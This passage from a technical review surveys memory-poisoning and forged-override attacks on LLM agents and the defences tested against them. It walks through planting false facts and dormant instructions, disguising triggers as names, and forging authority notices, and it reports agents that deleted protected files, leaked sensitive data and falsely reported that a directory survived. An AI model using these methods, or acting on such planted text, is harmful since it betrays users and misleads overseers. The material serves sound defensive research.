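Both extractors sensibly look for constraints only in what the user writes, so a new rule declared on a web page should not enter the registry. But users paste emails and documents into their messages, and an extractor that processes the whole message may mistake a pasted sentence for the user's own. The extractor of Wang and colleagues also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret remarks like "do that going forward", and that message may repeat something from a stranger's email. STAR-Guard's extractor receives the descriptions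 of the available tools and the current state of the environment, so someone who can register a tool or name a shared file can add text to its input.

Such an attacker could try to make the extractor miss a constraint or record it too narrowly for it ever to apply. They could also flood the registry with spurious rules until the real ones no longer fit. A system that follows Santos-Grueiro's advice would then halt the agent. A false prerequisite might be the most dangerous result, because STAR-Guard carries out missing prerequisites itself. If an attacker got the library to record that the assistant must share a report with a certain address before deleting it, STAR-Guard could send the report there. STAR-Guard requires both actions to concern the same object and checks the added action against the other stored rules, but neither precaution would help if the user had not forbidden sharing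 that file.

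## False constraints and facts planted in long-term memory

An attacker who cannot remove a constraint may be able to plant a false one in the agent's memory, or a false fact that changes how the agent applies a real constraint. AgentPoison (2024) needs direct access to the memory store, whereas a MINJA (2025) attacker only sends ordinary queries to a shared agent. These queries lead the agent to save its own answers as poisoned records, which it later retrieves when another user asks a question.

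AgentPoison and MINJA both suited memory that keeps text exactly as it arrives. Newer memory software, such as Mem0, uses a language model to pick out and rewrite the important facts in a conversation before storing them. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested both attacks on simulated personal, medical and financial agents, after adapting AgentPoison to work through conversation. With plain storage, AgentPoison succeeded on 43% to 72% of targeted queries and MINJA on 6% to 45%. With Mem0, AgentPoison succeeded on 0% to 2% and MINJA on 3% to 14%. AgentPoison relies on a trigger, a short phrase that causes the agent to retrieve the poisoned entry when the phrase appears in a later query. The newer memory systems tended to discard the trigger, reword it, or store it separately from the malicious content.

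This protection was a side effect of summarising, and an attacker who expects it can get around it. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that disguises the trigger as the name of a person, place or organisation, because summarisers tend to copy names exactly. It also joins the trigger to the malicious content in one coherent sentence. With one such entry among 2,000 harmless ones, the attack had a success rate of 91% to 95% on Mem0 and 77% to 90% on two other systems that process text before storing it.

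### How outside text gets into memory

An outsider who cannot talk to the agent depends on it to store something that it reads. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- explicit instruction: a sentence in an email or web page tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given;
- standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies;
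- compaction: the software summarises a session into memory when the history gets too long or the session ends;
- experience: the agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

They trace the success of attacks on these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague policies on what to save and don't tell the summariser to treat outside text differently. The other five are in the surrounding software, which stores without checking whatever the model selects, mixes all sources in one context, lets the length of outside text determine when compaction happens, and saves new skills without inspecting them. In some agents, it also revises a skill after each use and treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so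 a malicious step becomes more established over time.

MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark, has 3,240 test cases, each covering two sessions. In the first session, the user gives the agent a task that involves a document, email or other material containing the attacker's text. A language model then judges whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, and the write rate is the share of cases in which it does. In the second session, the user asks about a related subject, and the benchmark checks whether the planted entry affects what the agent does. A second rate measures how often it does, counting only the cases in which the agent stored the entry.

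The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal agents with long-term memory, using six classes of attack:

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later behaviour changed | Hermes: written | Hermes: later behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
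| Claim repeated so that the summariser treats it as important | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a successful past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task with a harmful step that the agent saves as a skill | – | – | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

The last attack does not apply to OpenClaw because it does not create skills from experience. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

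Dash and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the agents' policies on what to save. Hermes saves information much more freely, and it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach. The policy matters most for plausible false facts, which contain no command and are stored only if the model classifies them as worth keeping. Hermes stored 65% of them and OpenClaw 8%.

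The rest of the gap comes from how stored entries return to the model. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves an entry only if the agent calls a search tool. The effect is clearest for conditional commands. The two agents stored these at similar rates, 68% and 76%, but the commands changed later behaviour in 14% of cases for OpenClaw and 93% for Hermes.

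The agents also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one setting. Both ran only on GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the attacker's text beside the user's request, in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The direction of the gap is believable, but the exact rates may not carry over to other models or to real inboxes.

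### A false fact about what is allowed

An attacker can get around the office assistant's rule about company addresses by planting a false fact, without changing the rule. Suppose the attacker sends the employee what looks like a business newsletter. One item reports that a firm called Northgate Legal joined the company in March and that its staff are keeping their northgate-legal.example addresses. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant has instructions to save useful facts about the company, so it makes a note about Northgate. Two weeks later, "Dana from Northgate" emails to ask for the draft contract, and the busy employee tells the assistant to send it. The assistant checks its rule, retrieves the note, concludes that Dana has a company address, and sends the contract.

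The newsletter contains no instructions to the assistant, so a tool that looks for instructions has little to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four such tools on their attacks. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injections, did best. It caught 84% of attacks that used commands or conspicuous repetition, but only 42.5% of those whose text resembled ordinary content, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. PIGuard caught 52% of the first group and 18% of the second. CommandSans, which strips instructions from tool output, caught 68% and 28% but flagged 45% of harmless content. DataFilter, a model trained to remove injections, caught 29% and 11% and flagged 53%.

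Retraining on examples of memory poisoning helped only a little. It raised PIGuard's detection of plausible content to 47%, but lowered its detection of more obvious attacks to 48% and increased false alarms from 0.3% to 5%. Plausible content is hard to detect because the newsletter would read the same if the merger had really happened, and a checker would have to consult the company's records to find out whether it had.

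The phrasing of an attack can greatly affect whether a defense catches it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked simulated office assistants with emails and calendar invitations, such as a notice that a colleague's address had changed. They wrote each attack in two styles, one using firm instructions and the other using false statements or polite requests. PromptArmor caught 85% of the firm versions and 6% of the polite ones, while DataFilter caught none in either style.

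These attacks also worked well against the agents themselves. Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems with four models, after filling each memory with five days of ordinary office events. The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of cases, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60%. Most of the same agents almost never obeyed a standard AgentDojo command. The polite versions were less effective at making agents exceed their authority, for example by sending an email without the review that the user required. Agents tended to treat a polite suggestion to break a limit as optional, whereas using a false address didn't require them to break one.

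A policy gate would stop the email to Northgate if it had its own list of company domains, but not if it looked them up in the agent's memory. If a constraint is kept outside the model, the facts it relies on also need to be stored where external text cannot change them.

### A memory that waits for a sensitive subject

A planted memory can also stay dormant until the user shares sensitive information. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that starts with one email. When the assistant reads the inbox, it stores an instruction to watch for a subject such as tax and forward what the user says about it. Many sessions later, when the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income and employer, the assistant sends that message to the attacker.

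The researchers built an email assistant and gave it four types of memory in turn: an explicit list that the agent edits, a searchable archive of past conversations, a sliding window of recent history, and Mem0. The attack targeted five subjects: finance, health, law, tax and identity documents.

The attacker knows the assistant's prompt, tools and memory type but has no access to the model's weights. An automated search uses one language model to propose versions of the email, runs the assistant on each, and uses another model to explain why the unsuccessful versions failed. Piet and colleagues repeated this search for each combination of subject, memory type and defence, so every defence faced an adaptive attack. They then tried the best email on four new cases per subject, 20 in total, so a 5% success rate means the attack worked in one case.

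They tested four defences:

- user text only: the software stores what the user writes and discards the assistant's replies and all tool output;
- no writes after reading mail: once the assistant has opened the inbox, nothing else from that session enters memory;
- short entries: the software limits each stored entry to 80 characters, so that a long instruction gets cut off or split up;
- information-flow labels: the software marks anything that outside content may have influenced, and blocks outgoing mail in any session that uses it.

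The table shows results when 100 harmless sessions separate the poisoned email from the sensitive conversation. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task with no attacker. A dash means the defence does not apply.

| Model and defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Searchable archive | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
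| Gemini, user text only | – | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Gemini, no writes after reading mail | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Gemini, short entries | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | – |
| Gemini, labels | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, no defence | 15% / 62% | 85% / 80% | 80% / 99% | 60% / 84% |
| GPT-5-mini, user text only | – | 0% / 69% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 71% |
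| GPT-5-mini, no writes after reading mail | 0% / 51% | 0% / 62% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, short entries | 0% / 53% | 0% / 76% | 15% / 88% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, labels | 0% / 40% | 0% / 54% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 58% |

Shortening entries was the weakest defence, because the search found instructions that fitted within 80 characters. Storing only the user's text worked well but made the assistant forget its own work, such as a study plan it had proposed. With Gemini and the searchable archive, success on tasks that depended on the assistant's earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%. Under the two defences that restrict writing to memory, the attack sometimes still succeeded in 5% of cases. These successes may have nothing to do with memory, since the attack on Gemini also succeeded in 5% of cases when the assistant had no memory.

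The rates are less stable than the table shows. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 harmless sessions into 20 random orders, the attack on recent history succeeded every time in 14 of the orders and much less often in the other six. They also tested the emails designed for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5, without searching for new ones. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with the archive, 35% with recent history, 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. A search aimed directly at GPT-5 would probably find emails that succeed more often.

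### What labels can guarantee

Information-flow labels were the only defence that stopped the attack in every configuration, and Piet and colleagues formally prove that they must. Each session starts untainted and becomes tainted if the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. Anything the assistant stores after that is also tainted, and the software blocks outgoing mail from tainted sessions. The planted instruction can only take effect once it is retrieved into the model's context, but retrieving it taints the session and so disables the email tool the attack needs. The attack therefore fails even if the model treats the instruction as genuine.

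This would also stop the Northgate attack. The note about Northgate came from an email, so retrieving it would prevent the assistant from sending the contract. The software only has to track whether an outsider may have influenced the note, not whether the note is false.

The drawback is that the labels restrict true notes as well as false ones. If the assistant learned a real colleague's new address from an email, it could remember the address but not send mail to it. It also could not read a message and reply to it in the same session unless the user intervened. In the experiment, tasks that combined reading and sending failed completely, though the averages in the table partly hide this. These limits would matter little for an assistant that mostly answers questions, but an email assistant would lose much of its purpose.

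The guarantee also covers only information leaving through the blocked tools. An assistant that has stored a false payment deadline can still repeat it to the employee, because answering a question does not require a blocked tool. This design labels whole sessions, so it can be less selective than systems that label individual pieces of data in tool calls.

### From storage to action, stage by stage

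Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe a related attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, which aims to plant a false memory about the user, such as "the user always wants exported files uploaded" to a certain address. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with the assistant, but cannot see the memory or the later conversation. The researchers searched for one reusable template that would get many different false memories stored from many different documents. They also reworded each false memory to maximise its average similarity to a set of questions likely to retrieve it.

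The tests covered 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. In 500 of them, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as how to handle files. The table shows how often the assistant stored the memory when the model itself controlled the memory tool, and how often it acted on a memory it had retrieved in a related conversation.

| Model | Preference stored | Action stored | Preference acted on | Action acted on |
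|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Storage rates were lower for every model when a separate program managed the memory. For GPT-5.5, they fell to 75% for preferences and 46.5% for actions. Retrieval depended almost entirely on the subject of the later conversation. A program that selected relevant memories returned the false one in 90% to 98% of related conversations and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The researchers measured retrieval and use on a common set of planted memories, so that they had enough cases to test even for models that rarely stored them. Across storage, retrieval and use combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related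 conversations for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions.

They also tried 25 attacks through the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory 24 times. These attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the result shows that the method also works on real products, but it is weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

Claude usually refused to store a false memory about an action, but acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference with Claude Opus 4.6. Their attack succeeded in only 12% of cases in Hermes, where Claude helped decide what to save, but in 88% when Claude answered from memories that separate software had written. The model seems much more likely to reject a stranger's text than a note in its own memory. A defence that relies on the model to detect a bad entry will probably work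 better before the entry is stored than after.

### Warning the model against bad entries

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based defences. The first added plain instructions not to form memories from outside content, and the second used automated search to improve those instructions. The third, Extreme Spotlighting, added a strict reminder to the usual markers around outside text. The fourth combined the plain instructions with markers. The researchers then searched again for an attack template, this time with access to the defended prompt.

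Plain instructions did little to reduce the storage of false preferences in most models. The optimised instructions cut the rate to 6.2% for Kimi and 2% or less for the other five models under the original attack, but under the adaptive attack it was 64.6% for Kimi, about 25% for DeepSeek and 15.2% for GPT-5.5. The combined defence kept the rate at 3.4% or below for four models under both attacks, but under the adaptive attack the rate was still 56.4% for DeepSeek and 26.4% for GPT-5.4. Claude and Gemini stayed at or near zero with every defence except the plain instructions. With those, Claude still stored 21% of false preferences under the original attack and 6.6% under the adaptive one.

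Neither set of instructions stopped the assistants from saving things when users asked, so adding the instructions has little downside. But how well they protect an assistant depends heavily on the model.

Detection worked better here than in MPBench. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The poisoned documents contain a recurring pattern of text designed to make the assistant save something. A newsletter with one false sentence has no such pattern, so the classifiers might do much worse on it.

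### Judging entries by source and content

A write policy can also use provenance, so that a claim from a stranger has a harder time entering memory than a statement by the user. AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, does this at three levels of strictness. At the simplest level, a language model just decides whether the entry will be useful. At the middle level, a language model gives each candidate entry four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

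usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. For origin, the user scores 1, an internal email 0.8 and an untrusted email 0.2. For type, an instruction scores 1, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. An instruction from an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it.

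This scoring can miss malicious entries. A changed email address from the same stranger has a vulnerability of only 0.08. The Northgate note is a fact, so its vulnerability is zero whoever sent it, and the policy would store it as long as the model rated it useful. This helps explain why the middle policy still stored most of the malicious entries in the experiments.

The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any entry that the model considers likely to redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions. It then gives the remaining entries a weighted score, with a threshold of 0.4 for acceptance. An entry from an unknown outsider with full marks on everything else would score 0.7, so an untrusted source alone is not enough for rejection. The decision depends mainly on whether the model recognises the danger. The policy let through an average of 15% of malicious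 entries with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, removing entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest policy, this screening brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama. On ordinary work, most measures of answer quality fell by only a few hundredths of a point. But Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who had read the checklist could present a false address as a routine correction that agrees with everything else in memory.

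Filters that ignore where an entry came from did poorly against an attacker who had prepared for entries to be rewritten. Wang and colleagues tried discarding entries to which a small language model assigned low probability. At the strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. When they had another model paraphrase both the entries and the later queries, the attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases.

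### Attacks across many tasks and copies

More recent attacks are designed for the whole path through memory. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, found that earlier methods were often self-defeating. Rewording the attacker's text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the share of attacks that survived storage from 59% to 47%. Summarising the text for storage then removed some of the wording meant to help retrieval.

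PipePoison runs each draft of the attack text through a local copy of the agent and its memory, finds the stage where it fails, and revises only the part meant for that stage. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory software, it changed the agent's behaviour in 73% of cases, about 19 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. It did so even though the memories also held the correct answers. With any one of eight defences in place, it still succeeded in 41% to 66% of cases.

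*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how one poisoned tool result affects an agent over a long series of ordinary tasks. The agent, running GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through sequences of AgentDojo tasks with each of five memory systems. With a plain injection, it pursued the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When an automated search tailored the injected text to each memory system, the range was 9% to 46%.

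The memory system Graphiti was at the bottom of that range even though it stored the tailored text every time. Its search returns short statements about how people and things are related, and in a run the researchers inspected, these statements left out the attacker's instruction. Letta was at the top, but its rate fell to zero when Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from different areas. The other systems' rates fell to between 1.5% and 5.3%.

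These rates count every later task, including those unrelated to the attack, while PipePoison's much higher rates come only from questions in the area it targeted. A low rate per task can also add up over time. With the memory system Memora, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences.

Poisoned entries also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, and that record then supports the same false claim. In the runs with tailored text on tasks from a single area, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one of these later records. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like established practice. This is a problem for defences that judge a memory by its consistency with other memories.

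It also means deleting the original entry may not repair the memory. If the assistant has already sent Dana three documents and noted each one, its records will still show Northgate as a normal recipient after an administrator removes the false note. The labels that Piet and colleagues tested would cover these later notes, because anything the assistant writes after retrieving a tainted memory is marked as tainted too. But they would also mark every genuine note from the same sessions. After months of reading mail every day, an assistant could have few memories it can retrieve without losing the ability to send.

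## A forged override beside a stored constraint

An attacker can also leave a genuine constraint untouched and store a forged override beside it, such as a fake IT notice suspending the office assistant's rule about company addresses. The model then has to decide which record to follow.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested this situation with a file-management assistant that has a deletion tool. One memory record tells the assistant to preserve a project directory. The attacker adds another record, written like an official high-priority notice, that orders a deletion. The attacker can write to memory or influence tool results, but cannot change the system prompt or the software around the model. The attack counts as successful if the model issues a structured call to the deletion tool. Leong simulated the tool so that no real files were at risk.

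### Why the success rates differ

Leong first tried one fixed wording of the attack, which named the protected directory, on 45 models with at least 150 trials per model. The system prompt told the assistant to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. On vulnerable models, the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the forged record every time, while none of the eight Claude models did. The claim of authority doesn't explain all of these deletions, because Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the same order in 62% of trials without the claim and in 100% with it.

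In a second experiment, Leong tried 50 different wordings on 29 models, ten times each. These wordings did not name a directory, so the model chose what to delete. The success rate then depends heavily on which choices count:

| What counts as a success | Average of 29 models | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected directory | 1.2% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| A call that names the protected directory or one that contains it | 12.9% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
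| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 89.8% | 38.0% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from models that chose the parent directory. Leong chose the first rule before collecting data and added the second after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the second rule better fits the purpose of the preservation record, since deleting a directory usually deletes everything inside it. Two language models judged what the assistants wrote in these cases. Both agreed that the assistant reported a deletion in 94% of them, and that in 62% it also said or implied that the protected directory had survived.

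The 12.9% average is also lower than the fixed-wording rates because it includes eight models with no successes under that rule. Its 95% confidence interval is 6.6% to 20.1% and applies only to these 29 models, which Leong chose because they were available.

### Permissive and restrictive system prompts

In another experiment, Leong compared the permissive system prompt with a restrictive one that gave the assistant read-only access and prohibited deletion. With the fixed wording, the success rate fell under the restrictive prompt from 96% to 40.5% for o4-mini and from 24% to 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three models rarely or never deleted anything under either prompt. The user's request also differed between the two conditions, so the system prompt may not account for the whole effect.

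A larger test used the restrictive prompt with 50 new attack wordings on 15 models. The overall success rate was 1.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions. How well a clear prohibition in the system prompt works depends on the model and on how the conversation is laid out. Leong ran the same wordings on GPT-4.1-nano, also with a restrictive prompt. The model deleted files in 51% of trials when the conversation ended with a tool result and in 68% when it ended with a user message.

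Some of the zeros are also uninformative. When the layout ended with a tool result, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never obeyed the attacker, but it also carried out none of the 50 authorised deletions.

### A request with no claim of authority

Leong also replaced the forged notice with a casual message from a colleague, who asked for the deletion and said the directory held only old scratch files. All ten models tested made the deletion call, in 71 to 150 of 150 trials each. Six of them, including both Claude models, obeyed the casual request more often than the forged notice, which they followed in at most 40 of 150 trials. Official language seems to have made these models less likely to comply. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 never obeyed a record full of override markers, but it obeyed a calm request for routine maintenance in 84% of trials.

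This experiment had a permissive system prompt and no preservation record, so a model that follows the casual request isn't breaking a rule. The result shows that models readily act on unverified text in memory, whether or not it claims authority.

When a restriction is in place, a false claim of permission can still lead a model to break it. Leong gave three models a system prompt that limited them to read-only access and had the user ask for a deletion. When memory contained a false record that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini made the deletion call in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. A record of the same length with a practical reason for the deletion had no effect on any of the models.

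### Asking the model to check

The first version of Leong's paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 98.7% of trials and made the deletion call in 99.3%. The detection score came from a keyword search that also matched statements that there was no sign of fabrication, so it does not show that the model recognised the attack and obeyed it anyway. When Leong repeated the experiment, two language models judged GPT-4.1-mini's 150 responses and never both concluded that it had called the record fabricated. In a further run with ten models, only 25 of 509 deletions came with an expression of doubt in the same response.

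Asking a model to look for forgeries can help, but the wording matters a lot. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials when told to report fabricated claims. It deleted them in all 150 trials when given a longer instruction to say whether any claims were authentic or fabricated and then proceed with the request.

Leong also used a language model to search for ways around a prompt defence that had reduced the standard attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 99% to 0%. Within 50 queries, the search found a wording that worked every time. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 found nothing in 900 queries.

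Leong is the sole author, and nobody has independently replicated the experiments. The second version also withdraws three claims from the first: that vendors had been notified, that code and data were public, and a total trial count that Leong could not reproduce. It comes with no code or data. Leong accessed the commercial models through a gateway and could not confirm which model versions produced the responses. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the large effect of scoring and wording on the same models is harder to dismiss.

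### Signed records and limited tokens

Leong's alternative is to check memory records before the model reads them, and to check deletions again before they run. The first check uses an HMAC, a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Leong calls this a signature, although the programs that write and verify records share the same key. The defence works as follows:

1. An authorised program writes a memory record and computes a tag from the key, the record's content, its source, the time and a hash of the previous record.
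2. Before the record enters the model's context, a separate program recomputes the tag. It drops the record if the tags differ, if the record is too old or if the agent has already used it.
3. When a deletion has the owner's approval, the software issues a token that names the tool, the directory it may touch and an expiry time. The token works once, and the model never sees it.
4. If the model proposes a deletion, a policy gate reads the path in the call and follows any symbolic links, which are file-system shortcuts, to the real location.
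5. The gate runs the call only if that location is inside the token's directory. Otherwise, it returns a refusal to the model.

Leong tested this system in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 trials, the record was forged, altered after signing, replayed or unsigned, and the first check rejected all 750 before the model ran. In the other 600, the model received its input and could propose actions.

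Across all trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete a file outside a token's directory, and the gate denied all of them. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a symbolic link inside that directory that led outside it. A check that compared only the text of the paths would have allowed all 34.

These checks follow fixed rules, so a score of 750 out of 750 shows that the code did what it was written to do in these cases. The score doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would find a flaw. In separate testing, a signed record dated ten minutes in the future passed the age check, a flaw that Leong corrected.

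With the defence in place, the agents still carried out at least one approved deletion in 120 of 150 trials, and in 144 of 150 when Leong allowed longer outputs. But the test system rejects any record more than five minutes old, so it would be useless for a rule that has to stay in memory for months. Another of Leong's implementations uses a counter to detect replays, which seems better suited to such a rule.

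### A genuine signature on a bad instruction

In 42 trials, an authorised source signed a record containing the attacker's request, the software held a valid token, and the request concerned files inside the token's directory. The agent deleted files in 31 of these trials. The signature was genuine and the deletion was within scope, so neither check blocked it. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds.

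The office assistant could fail in the same way. If it reads a newsletter and writes a note about Northgate Legal, the assistant's own software signs the note. The signature proves that the assistant wrote the note and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Northgate belongs to the company or that anyone should send it a contract.

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) found the same limit with a simulated assistant that answers questions about company policy. An intruder who wrote false policies directly into the memory database succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases without a defence, and in none once the software required signatures. A legitimate user who could only talk to the assistant still succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases when planting the same kind of entry, because the software signed it.

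Sharma adds a second defence, which limits how often a signed false entry can affect the answer. The software retrieves 20 entries, gives the model a random five of them, and repeats this to get five answers. If one of the 20 entries is false, it appears in a given sample with probability 5/20, or 0.25. For a false answer to win a majority, the entry must appear in at least three of the five samples, and the probability of that is

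10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The measured attack success rate was 8.0% over 450 trials, but the upper bound rises to 68% with three false entries, which an ordinary user could easily plant. The vote also relies on a language model that labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. A deployed system probably could not assign these labels without already knowing the right answer.

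### Checking the history behind a record

An agent's summary of an outsider's text can hide the text's origin, because the summary carries the agent's own signature. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore stores a list of the earlier entries that influenced each new one and an estimate of how strongly they did. If a strong chain of influence leads back to an untrusted source, the agent can still read the entry but cannot use it to justify a sensitive action such as sending email. This is more selective than the session-wide labels that Piet and colleagues tested.

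In scripted tests of three memory attacks, signatures alone stopped one, and signatures combined with this history stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also tested live models on a document that the agent summarised in one session and recalled in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in five of 20 trials with no defence and in none with the full system.

The estimate of influence is the weak point, because each rewrite can make the original source harder to recognise. In one scripted test, the estimate started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further step. After five steps it was about 0.22, so a system that ignored links below 0.30 would lose track of the source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, in which a trusted monitor ties an entry's authority to its original source so that rewriting the entry cannot change its authority.

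*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studied an attacker who controls a plugin with permission to write to memory and uses it to plant false records that a required check has already taken place. Signatures did not stop the attack, which succeeded with reworded forgeries in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, about the same rate as with no defence.

The proposed solution is a separate log that only the software carrying out the agent's actions can write to. When the agent proposes to skip a check on a medical record, for example, the software looks in the log for a completed check on that record and runs the check if it doesn't find one. This stopped all 300 reworded attacks on each of three models and never blocked a legitimate skip. However, the log covers only the decisions that developers connect to it, and an old check counts forever unless they add an expiry date.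 A log of actions also can't show whether somebody had permission, which requires a record of who granted it.

### Authenticating the operator

Signatures can protect instructions as well as memories. In *Signed-Prompt* (2024), software replaces sensitive commands from authorised users with secret strings, so the word "delete" in a stranger's email should not trigger a deletion. *FATH* (2024) puts authentication tags around the user's instructions, asks the model to tag its response to them, and uses code to extract only that response. Both methods depend on the model to separate authorised instructions from other text. *A2AS* (2025) has software check a hash on each prompt before the model processes it. This can expose an altered prompt, but it doesn't control what the model does with the text.

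Other designs attach permissions that software can enforce. *Encrypted Prompt* (2025) adds a list of permitted actions to each user prompt. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) signs every prompt, including those an agent writes for its own sub-tasks, and lets a derived prompt add restrictions but never remove them.

If the office assistant worked this way, a sub-task such as summarising a newsletter could run without permission to send email, and nothing in the newsletter could restore that permission. A forged IT notice could not suspend the rule about company addresses either, even if the model treated the notice as genuine, because the attacker would need the operator's key to change the permissions.

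## Product incidents: memories and permission files the agent could change

Most of the attacks described so far targeted systems that researchers had built for testing. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that outside content can change the saved memories of products people use. Others found that some coding agents could edit the settings files that controlled their own permissions.

### Memories saved from a document or web page

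Google's Gemini can save facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. It generally avoids using sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a way around this precaution in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

Rehberger asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. The instructions led Gemini to end its summary with a condition that it should save certain facts about the user if they replied with a common word such as "yes". Gemini also asked a follow-up question. When Rehberger answered "yes", Gemini acted as if he had asked it to save the facts, and stored that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. It relied on the false age when later asked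 about it. Dash and colleagues later measured this type of conditional command in OpenClaw and Hermes.

The attack was a demonstration, and it depended on the user continuing the conversation. Gemini also displays a notice, with a link to the saved facts, whenever it uses the memory tool. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger reported no fix, although Google's product team had not ruled one out. SafeBreach (2026), a security company, also describes using the same delay against Gemini when Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from activating another agent immediately.

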